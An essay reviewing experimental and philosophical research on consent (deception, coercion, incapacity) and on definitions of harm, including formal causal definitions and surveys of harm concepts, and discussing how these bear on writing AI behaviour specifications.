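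Sommers takes these results to show that people regard deceived agreement as real consent. The results show more clearly that people think it is better than no agreement. Sophia's rating of 42 is below the midpoint and 25 points below the ankle patient's 67, although both surgeons told the same lie about insurance. Participants also voted as jurors on whether the surgeon had committed battery, defined in the question as intentionally touching someone without their authorisation. Even in the version with the lie, 60% voted that he had. The bunion story emphasised that the surgeon knew Sophia would have to pay when he operated, and one accompanying question described the operation as "against her wishes". Either detail may have lowered the ratings. Whatever the reason, a specification writer who had seen only the ankle result would be too confident that people regard agreement obtained by a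 doctor's lie as consent.

The third study gives better evidence against Westen's explanation. Sommers first asked 100 people to rate how wrong it would be for a man to use various methods to get a woman to sleep with him. They rated lying about being married about as wrong as threatening to spread her embarrassing secret (92 and 91 out of 100). Another 111 people then read that Kevin had used one of these two methods on Ann. Ann acquiesces in both stories, so people who took "consent" to mean acquiescence should have given both stories similar consent ratings.

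| Question about Ann | Kevin lies | Kevin threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Did she consent? | 76 | 31 |
| Did she have sex of her own free will? | 84 | 30 |
| Did she do so voluntarily? | 85 | 33 |
| Did she give Kevin permission? | 82 | 57 |
| Did she let him? | 83 | 57 |

Participants explained that Ann could have said no when she was deceived but had no real choice when she was blackmailed. Their ratings of how wrongly Kevin acted did not significantly predict their ratings of Ann's consent.

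As the two lower rows show, participants did not treat "consent" and "permission" as synonyms. Under the threat, they were much more willing to say that Ann gave permission than that she consented. Readers of OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec may therefore think that "permission" requires less freedom than "consent" would.

Sommers then added a story in which Kevin buys Ann drinks until she can hardly stand and she agrees to sleep with him. On a scale from 1 to 7, 151 participants rated the sex as more consensual after the lie (5.5) than after the drinks (3.9) or the threat (3.2). Their ratings of whether it was rape were 1.8 for the lie and just over 4 for the drinks and the threat. Sommers concludes that people see consent in cases of deception but not coercion or incapacity. The results for the threat support this. The consent rating for the drinks is almost exactly at the midpoint, which shows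 that people think being very drunk weakens consent, but not that most people think it removes it.

### Essential and material lies

Participants were more willing to say that someone had consented after a lie than after an equally wrong threat. Many blamed the deceived person for not checking, since Ann could have asked around about Kevin and the ankle patient could have telephoned his insurer. But this blame doesn't seem to explain the difference, because participants could just as easily have blamed the blackmailed Ann for telling Kevin her secret, or the drunk Ann for drinking, and they still thought those two had consented less.

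Another possibility is that people equate consent with wholehearted wanting. One participant wrote that Ann wanted to have sex with Kevin "at that moment, given what she knew". Sommers tested this idea in a fourth study, with 152 participants. In one story, Alexandra has spent the night with Mike. While he is out getting coffee in the morning, his identical twin gets into her bed, pretends to be Mike and asks if she would like to have sex. She says yes. She wants it as much as the other deceived women do, but participants gave her consent a mean rating of 26. In parallel stories, the woman's consent was rated 46 when the man lied about having HIV and 79 when he lied about being married. The corresponding ratings for rape were 73, 34 and 5.

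People may judge impersonation differently because they care so much about whom they sleep with, or because the partner's identity is part of what the act is. A lie is material if it is about any fact that would have changed the person's decision, and essential if it is about what the act itself is. The twin's lie is both, so to separate these explanations, Sommers's fifth study used stories in which the more essential lie mattered less to the person who heard it.

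Brett, for instance, volunteers to let a professor examine him in front of medical students because he wants to spend his time where it will do the most good. In one version, the professor falsely says the students will learn something new. In the other, the professor promises to examine Brett's abdomen but examines his ears instead. Brett cares much more about not wasting his time than about which part of his body is examined, which he hardly minds. In another pair, Steve buys a toy to give away, only because the purchase earns points towards a trip to Europe. The shop lies to him either about the points or about which toy he is buying, a bicycle or a camera. In the last pair, a tattoo artist lies to Amber either about which part of the body a local religion considers an offensive place for a tattoo or about whether the tattooed word will be Japanese or Chinese.

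Each of the 604 participants read one version of one story. They recognised that the lies about usefulness, points and offence mattered more to the victims, but they judged that there was less consent after the lies about ears, cameras and Chinese. The difference was similar in size across all three stories and works out to a Cohen's *d* of about 0.7.

Sommers proposes that, in the ordinary concept of consent, a lie defeats consent only when it turns the activity into a different one, as when the wrong person gets into bed or the wrong part of the body is examined. Other lies leave consent in place, however much the victim cared about the truth. Because this standard is the same for everyone, whatever their priorities, Sommers finds the concept illiberal and does not think the law should simply adopt it.

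The proposal resembles the old legal distinction between fraud in the factum, a lie about the act itself, which voids consent, and fraud in the inducement, a lie about a side matter, which doesn't. Critics complain that judges have no principled way to tell the two apart. In 1888 a New York court upheld the kidnapping conviction of a man who had lured a young woman onto a ship to Panama by promising her work as a governess, when he meant to put her in a brothel. Two years later, another New York court found no kidnapping when a man boarded a ship to Mexico expecting 35 US dollars a month for railway work that paid one Mexican dollar. The cases could be distinguished because the first lie concerned the kind of work and the second only the pay. But they could also be treated alike, because both victims knew they were boarding a ship and both lies concerned what would happen after it docked.

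As the philosopher Alan Wertheimer put it, "Everything turns on the way in which a case is described." This may be why the HIV stories divided people. Someone who describes the act as sex will think the woman knew what she was agreeing to, while someone who describes it as exposure to a virus will think she didn't.

If our only evidence that a lie is essential is that people think it defeats consent, the rule is circular and can't predict anything about a new case. Sommers (2023), in *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, therefore looked for a measure of essence that doesn't refer to consent. Cognitive scientists use certain phrasings to find out how people mentally organise an action. In the "by" test, for example, we can say that a woman woke the baby by slamming the door, but not that she slammed the door by waking the baby. Such differences show which description of an act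 people treat as more basic. Another test uses the phrase "basically doing". Sommers found that the "by" test predicted judgments of consent but the "basically doing" test did not.

The success of the "by" test supports the proposal because it suggests that "essential" can mean something definite. The failure of the other probe matters as much in practice, because someone drafting an instruction would naturally explain an essential lie as a lie about what is basically going on, and that wording picks out the wrong cases. Since only one of the two measures worked, the "by" test also needs to be tried on new stories, ideally with the predictions written down beforehand.

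### The ability to decide and the use of it

The story about drinking left open how incapacity affects consent, because a drunk person is less able to think and also usually thinks less. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, separated the ability to think from its use. A competent adult, for example, may agree to an operation without thinking about it. Many philosophical accounts treat consent as valid only if the decision itself is rational or reflects the person's own values.

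In their first study, a character agrees to surgery, to sex or to a police search of his home. He is either an able adult who weighs the decision carefully, an equally able adult who gives it no thought, or someone incapable of weighing it. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with three statements, one of which was that his "yes" didn't count as consent. The researchers combined the ratings so that higher scores meant more consent. The second study used only surgery but gave concrete reasons for the lack of thought: impulse, peer pressure, superstition or a failure to find out the facts. Participants also read that the operation was wrong for the thoughtless patient and right for the careful one.

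| Study | Participants | Able and careful | Able but thoughtless | Unable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, sex or police entry | 364 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Surgery, with concrete failures | 384 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Sale of a bracelet | 153 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 2.8 |

In the first two studies, being unable to decide lowered the ratings but deciding thoughtlessly did not, even though participants in the first study recognized that the careful man was more likely to have made the right choice. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers conclude that most people think valid consent depends on having the capacity to make one's own decisions, not on using it. The evidence that careful thought makes no difference is modest. In the second study, the data were just under three times as probable if there was no difference between the careful and thoughtless patients as if there was one. The patient who hadn't informed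 himself also scored closer to the patient who was unable to do so than to the careful one. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers suggest that participants may have absorbed the medical norm of informed consent, though the pattern may also be due to chance.

Consent ratings were above the midpoint of 4 in both studies, even for the men who were unable to decide. Most participants seem to have thought that these men gave weaker consent rather than none.

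The third study produced larger differences. In its vignette, Jessica is in hospital, and Sam asks if he can sell her precious diamond bracelet. He cares only about the money and suspects that she will regret it. She agrees, either after careful thought, without any thought, or while on medication so strong that she can't think. An innocent buyer, Melanie, then pays for the bracelet. Consent ratings were a full point lower when Jessica hadn't thought than when she had thought carefully, and they were well below the midpoint when she couldn't think. Opinions about ownership followed the same order, with 81% saying the bracelet now belonged to Melanie when Jessica had thought carefully, 57% when she hadn't thought, and 21% when she couldn't. Participants therefore treated consent as something that affects other people's rights.

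The drop for thoughtlessness is harder to interpret. Participants rated the thoughtless Jessica as less *able* to decide rationally than the careful one, although the story described their abilities in the same terms, so some of the drop may reflect doubts about her capacity. The researchers also excluded half of the original 303 participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks, which left groups of 43, 49 and 61. Excluding this many people can undo some of the balance that random assignment creates.

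### How precise a rule the experiments support

Most of these results fit the rule that someone who says yes has consented if they can weigh the decision, nobody has threatened them into it, and they know what is being done and by whom. Under this rule, a lie about anything else can be a serious wrong without cancelling consent. The rule describes what majorities of American participants said, and it is more reliable for typical cases in each category than for borderline ones. It is clear about Frank's marriage and the impersonating twin but not about HIV, and the bunion story shows that even a lie about money can make people doubt that the patient consented.

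There is little evidence on moderate pressure, the range that matters most. Sommers tested only one threat, to expose a secret, in both comparisons with deception. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers tested peer pressure, and most participants judged that a man who could have resisted it still gave valid consent. Many everyday pressures fall between these two, such as a threat to end a relationship or a brother's constant nagging. Participants in Sommers's preliminary survey rated how wrong several such threats were, but not how they affected consent. The way someone asks can also matter. Rachel Schlund, Sommers and Vanessa Bohns reported in 2024 that people feel freer to agree to a request when someone has given them the words for refusing it.

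In Sommers's stories, the person who lies is always the one seeking consent. None of the stories involves someone acting honestly on consent that another person's lie produced, as Claude would if it gave the fasting man his plan. Participants might see his consent as stronger because Claude didn't deceive him, or they might see no difference because he is equally mistaken. If the rule does extend to him, the seller's lie is probably material rather than essential, since he knows that he will go without food for ten days and is wrong only about what this will achieve. Most people would then say that he consented. The stories also leave out silence and half-truths, which are more likely than outright lies when an assistant summarises a long document and omits a drawback.

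For models that act on a computer, it can be hard to decide what counts as the same act. Suppose a model tells a user that deleting old files will make the machine faster, and the user agrees. If the model knows that deleting them won't help, its lie is material, and the rule implies that the user consented. If it says it will delete the files but sends them to a stranger, the lie is essential. But if the user was thinking of old documents and the model deletes old photographs, people could see this as either the act the user agreed to or a different one. The "by" test might settle such cases, but someone would have to try it on them.

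Users also agree in ways that the stories don't cover, by typing a reply, clicking a button or accepting terms of service. The form of agreement can affect how binding it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes 2015 work by Tess Wilkinson-Ryan and David Hoffman, whose participants treated privately signing a contract as more binding than informally telling the other party that they agreed. *Forms of Commitment* (2026), by Sommers and Bohns, directly compares written and verbal consent in three experiments. Someone adapting the vignettes for a specification should therefore vary the form of agreement as well as the lie, because people may not give a click on a permission box the same weight as a spoken "yes" to a surgeon.

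## The comparison that a definition of harm leaves open

A model that understands consent correctly still has to decide whether there is any harm to consent to. In the example of the two cafés, that depends on what the rival's losses are compared with. Many philosophers start from the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. As a formula:

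harm = max(0, B − A)

A is the person's actual welfare, and B is the baseline, which on this account is the welfare they would have had if the event had not happened. If a collision leaves a cyclist at 50 on some welfare scale and she would otherwise have been at 80, it has done her 30 units of harm. If A is higher than B, the event did no harm, and the difference is a benefit.

The account explains how a painless killing harms its victim, who loses the life they would have had. It also allows for greater and lesser harms. But without the advertisement the rival café would have kept its customers, so the account implies that the advertisement harmed the rival's owner, which few people would say. Anyone who wants the opposite verdict can choose a different B, such as what the rival would earn on a street where every café advertises, because the formula works equally well with either number.

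### Preemption and failure to benefit

In 2012, the philosopher Ben Bradley raised two kinds of case against the account and concluded that moral theory would do better without the concept of harm. Hanna (2015) defends the account against both kinds of case in *Harm*.

In a case of preemption, one cause does damage that a second cause was about to do anyway. For example, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. If harm means being worse off than one would have been without the event, neither event harmed Batman, even though he lost his life. He would have died without the heart attack anyway, and he was already dead before the cannonball could kill him.

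The same reasoning would clear a model that helped a stalker find someone's address if another chatbot would have helped instead. Anthropic's constitution allows a different answer because it treats counterfactual impact as one of eight factors. A harm can carry less weight because help was available elsewhere, but it still counts.

In reply, Hanna separates overall harm from *pro tanto* harm, which is harm in some respect. The heart attack is harmful in one respect, as one of a group of events that together cost Batman his life, but it is not harmful overall unless it hurt more than the cannonball would have. This is plausible for heart attacks but less so for people's actions. In another case Hanna discusses, a man called Knight chokes a philosopher, and only his anger-management training stops him from dismembering his victim instead. On the original account, the choking is a benefit overall.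 Hanna avoids this result by changing the baseline, and proposes that we compare a free act with what would have happened if the agent had not performed an act of that type. In this case, we would compare the choking with what would have happened if Knight had not tried to hurt the philosopher.

The other problem is that the account can count a failure to benefit someone as harm. Suppose Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, then changes his mind and keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, though many people would say that Batman merely failed to do him a favour. Hanna accepts the implication. If the Joker had talked Batman out of the gift, the Joker would have harmed Robin by depriving him of it. Batman's change of mind has the same effect on Robin, so it harms him too, if only slightly.

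Hanna suspects that people resist this conclusion because they "moralize" harm, meaning they call an act harmful more readily when they think it is wrong or badly meant. Moralizing harm may be a mistake, as Hanna believes, or part of the ordinary concept. The argument about Batman and the Joker can't settle which, because it assumes that only the effect on Robin matters.

Failure to benefit is the more common problem for an AI assistant, because nearly every short answer omits something that would have helped the user a little. If each omission counts as a harm, a model that minimises harm will keep adding advice.

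### Rival accounts

On causal accounts, harming someone means causing them to be in a bad state. These accounts differ over what makes a state bad, and Johansson and Risberg's *A Simple Analysis of Harm* gives counterexamples to each version. If a bad state must be bad in itself, as pain is, then killing someone painlessly is harmless. If a bad state is one in which the person is worse off than before, then a mother does not harm her recovering child by drugging him to keep him just as ill as he was.

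A third version combines causes with counterfactuals by defining harm as causing a bad state, meaning one that the person would have been better off without. Johansson and Risberg imagine a hundred fans queuing to cure Batman of a disease. The first 99 have the same pill, and the last has one that also tastes of strawberries and would leave him slightly better off. The first fan cures him. The nearest situation in which Batman isn't at his present level of welfare is one in which he gets the strawberry pill, so this version implies that the fan who cured him harmed him.

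Johansson and Risberg propose that to harm someone is simply to affect their well-being adversely. They don't define "adversely affect" any further, because they think we understand it well enough to see that neither causes nor counterfactuals capture it. The table compares their analysis with the counterfactual account and with the causal account that uses the person's earlier condition as its baseline. In the table's first case, the Joker could also have left Batman alone.

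| Case | Worse off than otherwise | Worse off than before | Adverse effect on well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes, and would otherwise have sprayed both | No harm | Harm | Harm |
| Batman keeps the clubs he meant to give Robin | Harm | No harm | Unclear |
| A mother's drug stops her child's recovery | Harm | No harm | Harm |

Johansson and Risberg count the "unclear" verdict on the golf clubs case as a strength, because philosophers disagree about the case and an accurate analysis should be unclear where the concept is. That is a fair defence of a conceptual analysis, but it offers little help to someone writing instructions for a model. If the model can't determine whether silence harms a user, it can't determine whether silence adversely affects the user either.

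Other philosophers define harm without a comparison. *Harm as negative prudential value* (2020) defines it as something that is bad for a person from that person's point of view. A surgeon therefore does harm by operating against a patient's will, but not by operating with consent. Under this definition, consent helps determine whether there is a harm, so a list like Anthropic's, which has consent as a separate factor, could count consent twice.

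### Two formal definitions made for AI

Computer scientists have tried to make harm precise enough for a machine to calculate. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the counterfactual account and add a model of causes, which lets them calculate what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. They compare the agent's action with a *default action*, which need not be doing nothing. In simplified notation, the harm of an action is

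h = Σ P(y\*) × max(0, U(default, y\*) − U(actual))

U measures the person's welfare, y\* stands for each outcome that might have followed the default action, and P(y\*) is the probability of that outcome given everything that actually happened.

The main example from Richens and colleagues shows why the comparison matters. Half of all patients with a disease die without treatment. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. A second cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Out of 100 patients, 80 survive on either treatment, so survival rates alone give no reason to prefer one. Compared with no treatment, the first saves 30 people who would have died and kills nobody. The second saves 40 who would have died but kills 10 who would have lived. Richens and colleagues let a designer give extra weight to those 10 deaths, so that an agent accepts a risk of harm only for a larger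 benefit.

The 10 deaths count as harm because the default is no treatment. Richens and colleagues show how the verdict changes with the default in two further cases, in which someone leaves a patient untreated and the patient dies. A bystander with no duty of care does no harm, because the default for a bystander is to do nothing. If a doctor's guidelines require treatment, the default is to treat, so the doctor's inaction has a positive expected harm. They treat the golf clubs in the same way. Someone who keeps clubs that were only a possible present harms nobody, but a shop clerk who withholds clubs that a customer has paid for harms the customer. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for finding the default and leave the choice to whoever applies the formula.

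Preemption requires another choice. If Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have robbed him, Alice's robbery isn't harmful under the basic formula. Richens and colleagues therefore also define harm along particular causal paths. They hold fixed the fact that Eve did not rob Bob, and Alice's robbery then counts as harmful. But they don't want to do this in every case. If Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve, the causal structure is the same as when Alice steals one dollar from Bob and so prevents Eve from stealing two. They think that Alice harmed Bob by the theft but, in the morally relevant sense, not by the shot. To get both verdicts, someone has to decide in each case whether to hold Eve's behavior fixed.

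Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a *default utility*, a level of welfare that need not result from any particular action. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- the person ends up below the default utility;
- the action, as opposed to some alternative, caused this outcome and not a better one.

Their definition of cause already allows for preemption. They test whether the heart attack caused Batman's death by holding fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him and asking what would have happened without the heart attack. He would have lived, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

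Whether an act counts as harm also depends on the default, the level of welfare with which the outcome is compared. Beckers and colleagues compare the golf clubs with a diner who decides not to tip a waiter. The two stories have the same causal structure and can involve the same welfare. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and almost always get them, the default is the waiter's welfare with a tip, so the diner does harm. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the diner does no harm. Beckers and colleagues say that many factors can affect the choice of default, and they give no general method for choosing it. They regard leaving the choice open as an advantage, because it shows what people disagree about when they disagree about harm.

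They also show that the list of alternatives can matter. In their example, a self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car, and its driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him. If the default is that Bob is unhurt, the car harmed him. The manufacturer can reply that he would have been injured more if the car had done nothing, so the harm was not "strict" under their definition. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved safely around the obstacle. If he is right and an alert counts as one of the car's options, the harm was strict.

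Each group has a counterexample to the other's definition. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who prescribes the recommended drug to a patient, who then has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the doctor took it and so did no harm, which seems wrong. Richens and colleagues would use no treatment as the default when the question is about the drug itself. Their own counterexample is an officer who doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, whom an enemy marksman then shoots dead. If the officer had attempted a rescue, a second marksman would have opened fire and the soldier would still have died. They calculate that the definition of Beckers and colleagues makes the officer's decision harmful, because it allows us to hold fixed the fact that the second marksman never fired.

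Neither objection helps much with choosing a baseline. Both definitions can give the intuitive answer in most of these stories, as long as the person choosing the default already knows that answer.

### An assistant that stays silent

Suppose a tenant asks an AI assistant to correct the spelling in a letter to her landlord. The letter shows that her right to reclaim her deposit expires tomorrow. The assistant corrects the spelling but doesn't mention the deadline. She posts the letter a week later and loses the deposit, and her welfare ends up at 40. Without the assistant, she would also have posted the letter too late and ended up at 40. A competent adviser would have pointed out the deadline, and she would have ended up at 70.

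| Baseline | B | A | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| A competent adviser | 70 | 40 | 30 |

People can agree on every fact and still choose different rows. They may disagree about whether the default action is only to correct the spelling or also to mention the deadline, on Richens and colleagues' definition, or about whether the default utility is 40 or 70, on Beckers and colleagues'. In either case, the assistant's silence, as opposed to a warning, caused the loss, but it counts as harm only if the default is above 40.

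Other baselines are possible. If the tenant would otherwise have used a careless chatbot whose bad advice left her at 20, the silent assistant benefited her by 20. The philosopher Alastair Norcross holds that an act can leave someone worse off than one alternative and better off than another, but that there is no further fact about whether it harms them. Eggleston, in *Some Acts Really Harm*, defends the standard account against this view. Johansson and Risberg object more generally to making harm depend on context. A person either performs an act or doesn't, so they find it hard to see how a prohibition on harming could apply if harm depended on context. A specification has the same difficulty if it prohibits harm without stating the baseline, because the model must then pick one itself and may pick a different one in the next conversation.

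### Finding the baseline with vignettes

No published experiment appears to have tested either formal definition on participants. Both groups of researchers rely on their own intuitions. Richens and colleagues cite psychological research in which people attributed harm more readily to an agent who caused it directly than to one who caused it as a side effect. That research bears on which causal paths people count, but not on which default they use.

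The nearest evidence concerns an unusual problem for the counterfactual account. If a policy changes which people are born, nobody born under it would have been better off without it, so it seems to harm none of them. In *Do People See a Problem in the Non-Identity Problem?*, Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota (2025) reproduced this structure by having 823 participants in the United States divide a dollar between themselves and a stranger. In one version, each possible amount would go to a different one of eleven recipients. Whoever received ten cents could not have received more, because a larger gift would have gone to somebody else. In a smaller experiment that they partly replicated, people gave less in this version and were less likely to say that giving nothing did harm. Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota found no such increase in selfishness. Their participants also generally rejected arguments such as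 the claim that using up resources can't harm future people who would not otherwise exist. These results suggest that many people don't apply the counterfactual account strictly, though how much someone gives away is only indirect evidence of what they mean by "harm".

A more direct test could build on the bystander and the doctor, who differ only in the care others expect of them. A researcher could describe the assistant in the tenant's story as either a spelling tool or a tenancy adviser that the tenant pays for. Without the assistant, the tenant would have missed the deadline anyway in half the versions, and in the other half a friend would have read the letter and noticed the date. In all four versions, the assistant stays silent and the tenant ends up at 40. The two baselines then predict different amounts of harm.

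| Version of the story | Compared with no assistant | Compared with expected care |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling tool, no friend | 0 | 0 |
| Spelling tool, helpful friend | 30 | 0 |
| Paid adviser, no friend | 0 | 30 |
| Paid adviser, helpful friend | 30 | 30 |

The two middle rows separate the hypotheses. If participants see harm only when there was a friend, they are comparing the outcome with a world without the assistant. If they see it only when the assistant was a paid adviser, they are using the expected standard of care. If they see harm in every version except the first, that would suggest they use whichever baseline is higher. The researcher should also look at each participant's pattern of answers, in case participants are split between the two baselines.

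The moralising that Hanna describes is the main threat to this experiment. A paid adviser who says nothing about a deadline has done something wrong, and participants may say "harmed" just to condemn the silence. One remedy is to add versions in which the adviser's silence is blameless, perhaps because a smudge on the scanned letter made the date look a month later. The tenant could still expect good advice, and she still ends up 30 units worse off than if she had received it. If participants stop saying that the adviser harmed her, their earlier answers probably reflected blame. Participants should also be able to answer that the assistant "failed to help", so that they don't have to choose between calling it harmful and approving of it.

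"Expected" is also ambiguous, because it can mean usual or required. American diners usually tip, and most people think they should, so the story of the waiter can't show which of these facts sets the baseline. A researcher could separate them by saying in one vignette that most assistants mention deadlines although none has promised to, and in another that this assistant has promised to although most don't. This matters for AI systems because their usual behaviour changes with every new model. If promises set the baseline, a developer can raise it by publishing a specification that commits its model to pointing out such deadlines. Failing to mention one would then count as harm, where before it was only unhelpful.

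## What surveys show about how people use the word "harm"

Psychologists have surveyed people about harm, though for other purposes, and nobody has run the experiment on the tenant's silent assistant. Some wanted to know why one person calls an office prank bullying and another calls it a joke. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* (McGrath and Haslam, 2020) measured how widely people apply four concepts connected with harm: bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma.

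### The Harm Concept Breadth Scale

McGrath and Haslam wrote 66 vignettes of 30 to 50 words each. They tested them on half of a sample of 350 Americans, kept the ten that worked best for each of four concepts, and checked the result on the other half. Participants read each vignette and rated their agreement with a statement such as "I believe this is an example of bullying", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). A person's score is their average rating across the 40 vignettes that were kept, and a higher score means the person applies the concepts more broadly.

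| Concept | Example of a vignette | Mean rating for the concept (1–6) |
|---|---|---|
| Bullying | Arlene has asked her colleagues to stop playing pranks on her, but sometimes they still do | 4.6 |
| Prejudice | Dolly clutches her purse, without realising it, as two African American men walk towards her | 4.3 |
| Trauma | Danny, who is 15, moves to another state and finds it hard to make friends | 4.2 |
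| Mental disorder | Sara dreads going on stage so much that she asks her school to mail her diploma | 3.5 |

Differences in breadth would affect how a model applies its instructions. Suppose a specification prohibits the model from assisting with bullying, and one of Arlene's colleagues asks it for ideas for the next prank. Someone with a broad concept of bullying would think the rule covers this request, while someone with a narrow one would see it as a request for a joke, which the rule allows.

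The scores are reliable in one sense. Cronbach's alpha measures how well the answers to a set of questions hang together, and 1 is the highest possible value. It was 0.89 in the first sample, 0.90 in a second American sample of 301 people and 0.87 among 339 psychology students in Australia. In its simplest form, for k questions whose answers have an average correlation of r with one another,

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

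In the first sample r was only 0.17, so the high alpha is largely due to the number of questions. Ten questions with the same r would give an alpha of 0.67. A score therefore reliably summarizes 40 judgments, but a person's verdict on Arlene only weakly predicts their verdict on Danny. Alpha also compares answers from a single sitting, so it doesn't measure whether people would answer the same way a month later.

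People who apply one of the four concepts broadly tend to apply the others broadly too, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.50. McGrath and Haslam fitted a statistical model in which one general factor, how broadly a person defines harm-related concepts overall, influences how broadly they define each one. Bullying had the strongest link to this factor and mental disorder usually the weakest. The model fitted the data acceptably on two common measures but fell well short of the recommended value on two others. McGrath and Haslam say they were not trying to optimise the fit and deliberately chose diverse concepts.

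McGrath and Haslam tested whether the general factor only reflects a tendency to apply every word broadly, which would have nothing to do with harm. They asked yes-or-no questions about doubtful members of neutral categories, such as "Is yeast an animal?" and "Is chess a sport?". The number of "yes" answers correlated with harm concept breadth at 0.22 among the Americans and −0.12 among the students, so this tendency explains little. A habit of agreeing with statements could still contribute, because agreement always counts as breadth on the main scale.

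In the second American sample, people tended to have broader concepts if harm mattered more in their moral judgments (a correlation of 0.44) or if they were more politically liberal (0.40). Women scored slightly higher than men, and neither age nor education made a significant difference. Among the students, the correlation with liberalism was 0.16, and people prone to negative emotions had somewhat broader concepts. The best predictors together explained 34% of the variation between people in the American sample and 12% among the students.

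McGrath and Haslam never ask whether anyone in the vignettes suffered harm. A participant can think that Dolly showed prejudice but that the two men noticed nothing and came to no harm, or that Sara is suffering although nobody has harmed her. The claim that concern about harm connects the four concepts comes from Haslam's theory, and the correlations support it only indirectly. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) describes research that shows a more direct link. People with broader concepts of sexism and sexual harassment were more likely to judge that sexist treatment at work had harmed a woman and that she deserved compensation.

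### Concept creep

The vignettes range from severe to mild because McGrath and Haslam based them on how each concept had changed over time. In 2016, Haslam had argued that psychology's concepts of harm keep expanding, a process he called concept creep. A concept creeps horizontally when people apply it to new kinds of thing, and vertically when they apply it to milder cases. In the 1970s, for example, researchers used "bullying" for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and directed at someone with less power. They later extended it horizontally to workplaces, the internet and shunning, and vertically to acts that are unintentional, happen only once, or target someone of equal or greater power.

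Much of the evidence comes from large collections of text. In books published between 1900 and 2007, moral language about harm became much more common from around 1980, while the other four kinds of moral language that researchers tracked did not show the same rise. But a word can become more common without changing its meaning. About 800,000 summaries of psychology articles published between 1970 and 2018 provide better evidence for Haslam's thesis, because some of the concepts also broadened. For example, authors came to associate "addiction" less with substances and more with behaviour such as gaming.

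Psychiatric diagnosis fits the thesis less well. Researchers pooled studies that had diagnosed the same people under successive editions of the American diagnostic manual, from 1980 to 2013. They found no general loosening, although attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, autism and a few other diagnoses expanded. One possible reason is that the manual lists criteria for each disorder, which may keep a term's meaning stable while everyday usage changes.

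McGrath and Haslam found no significant correlation between age and the breadth of people's concepts of harm, although older people might be expected to hold narrower concepts if these have broadened for decades. They suggest that 65-year-olds who do paid tasks online may differ from other people their age. Another possibility is that people update their vocabulary throughout their lives, in which case the broadening would not produce a gap between generations.

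These findings are a reason not to fix a definition permanently. A model given a specification with the 1970s definition of bullying would not count an anonymous online campaign by employees against their manager as bullying. A definition written in 2026 could become outdated in the same way. But concepts creep over decades, and developers revise their specifications far more often, so they have time to repeat a survey every few years and record the date of each one.

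If a developer leaves "harm" undefined, a model still learns the word from text written at many different times, and nobody has decided which period's usage it should follow. The newest usage isn't necessarily the best. Haslam and colleagues think that broader concepts can draw attention to suffering that people used to ignore, such as the neglect of children. They also warn that broader concepts may make people oversensitive to minor harms, trivialise severe ones and limit what people can say. A developer would have to weigh these effects before adopting the newest usage.

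Most of this research tracks words such as "bullying" and "trauma" rather than "harm" itself. Whether "harm" has also broadened may depend on how closely the word is tied to disapproval.

### Does "harmful" mean "wrong"?

Hanna suspected that people are more likely to call an act harmful if they think it is wrong. Some psychologists believe this is how moral judgment normally works. Schein and Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, argue that people understand immoral acts through a template in which someone intentionally damages a vulnerable victim. On their theory, seeing harm in an act makes it look immoral, and judging it immoral makes people see harm in it.

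Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward tested the second of these effects in 2014, using acts that have no obvious victim but that some people condemn. Participants tended to see victims anyway, and more so when they had to answer quickly. The researchers concluded that people perceive these victims intuitively and don't invent them afterwards to justify their disapproval. *The Moral Domain* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, still argues that perceived harm is important in moral judgment.

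In *Which appraisals are foundational to moral judgment?*, Piazza, Sousa and colleagues (2018) object to how researchers have measured harm. Several earlier studies used words such as "harmful" and "cruel", which can mean that an act causes suffering but often also imply that it is unjust. In one study, Schein and Gray classified theft and adultery as forms of harm. If "harmful" already implies "wrong", it is not surprising that judgments of harmfulness and wrongness correlate.

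Piazza and colleagues therefore asked about harm without using the word. In their first study, 155 Americans described something wrong that another person had done, and rated how wrong it was from 1 to 7. They also rated whether the act had caused someone pain or reduced someone's wellbeing, which gave a harm score, and whether it was unjust, unfair, selfish or dishonest, which gave an injustice score. Both scores predicted the wrongness ratings, but injustice predicted them more strongly, with a standardised weight of 0.48 compared with 0.29 for harm.

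In three further studies, all participants judged the same ten acts, such as kicking a dog, hiring only people of one's own race, and burning the national flag in private.

| Participants | Acts for which injustice predicted wrongness | Acts for which pain or reduced wellbeing did |
|---|---|---|
| 206 Americans | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 251 Americans, asked about "moral" wrongness | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10, one of them in the opposite direction |
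| 414 students in Greece | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The comparison somewhat favours injustice because "unfair" and "dishonest" are words of criticism, like "wrong", whereas "caused someone pain" is a description. Piazza and colleagues also ran the analysis without "unjust", but the three remaining words are critical too. The results don't prove that injustice is the foundation of moral judgment, but they do show that how wrong people think an act is doesn't always match how much it hurts someone. A specification needs to keep these two judgments separate.

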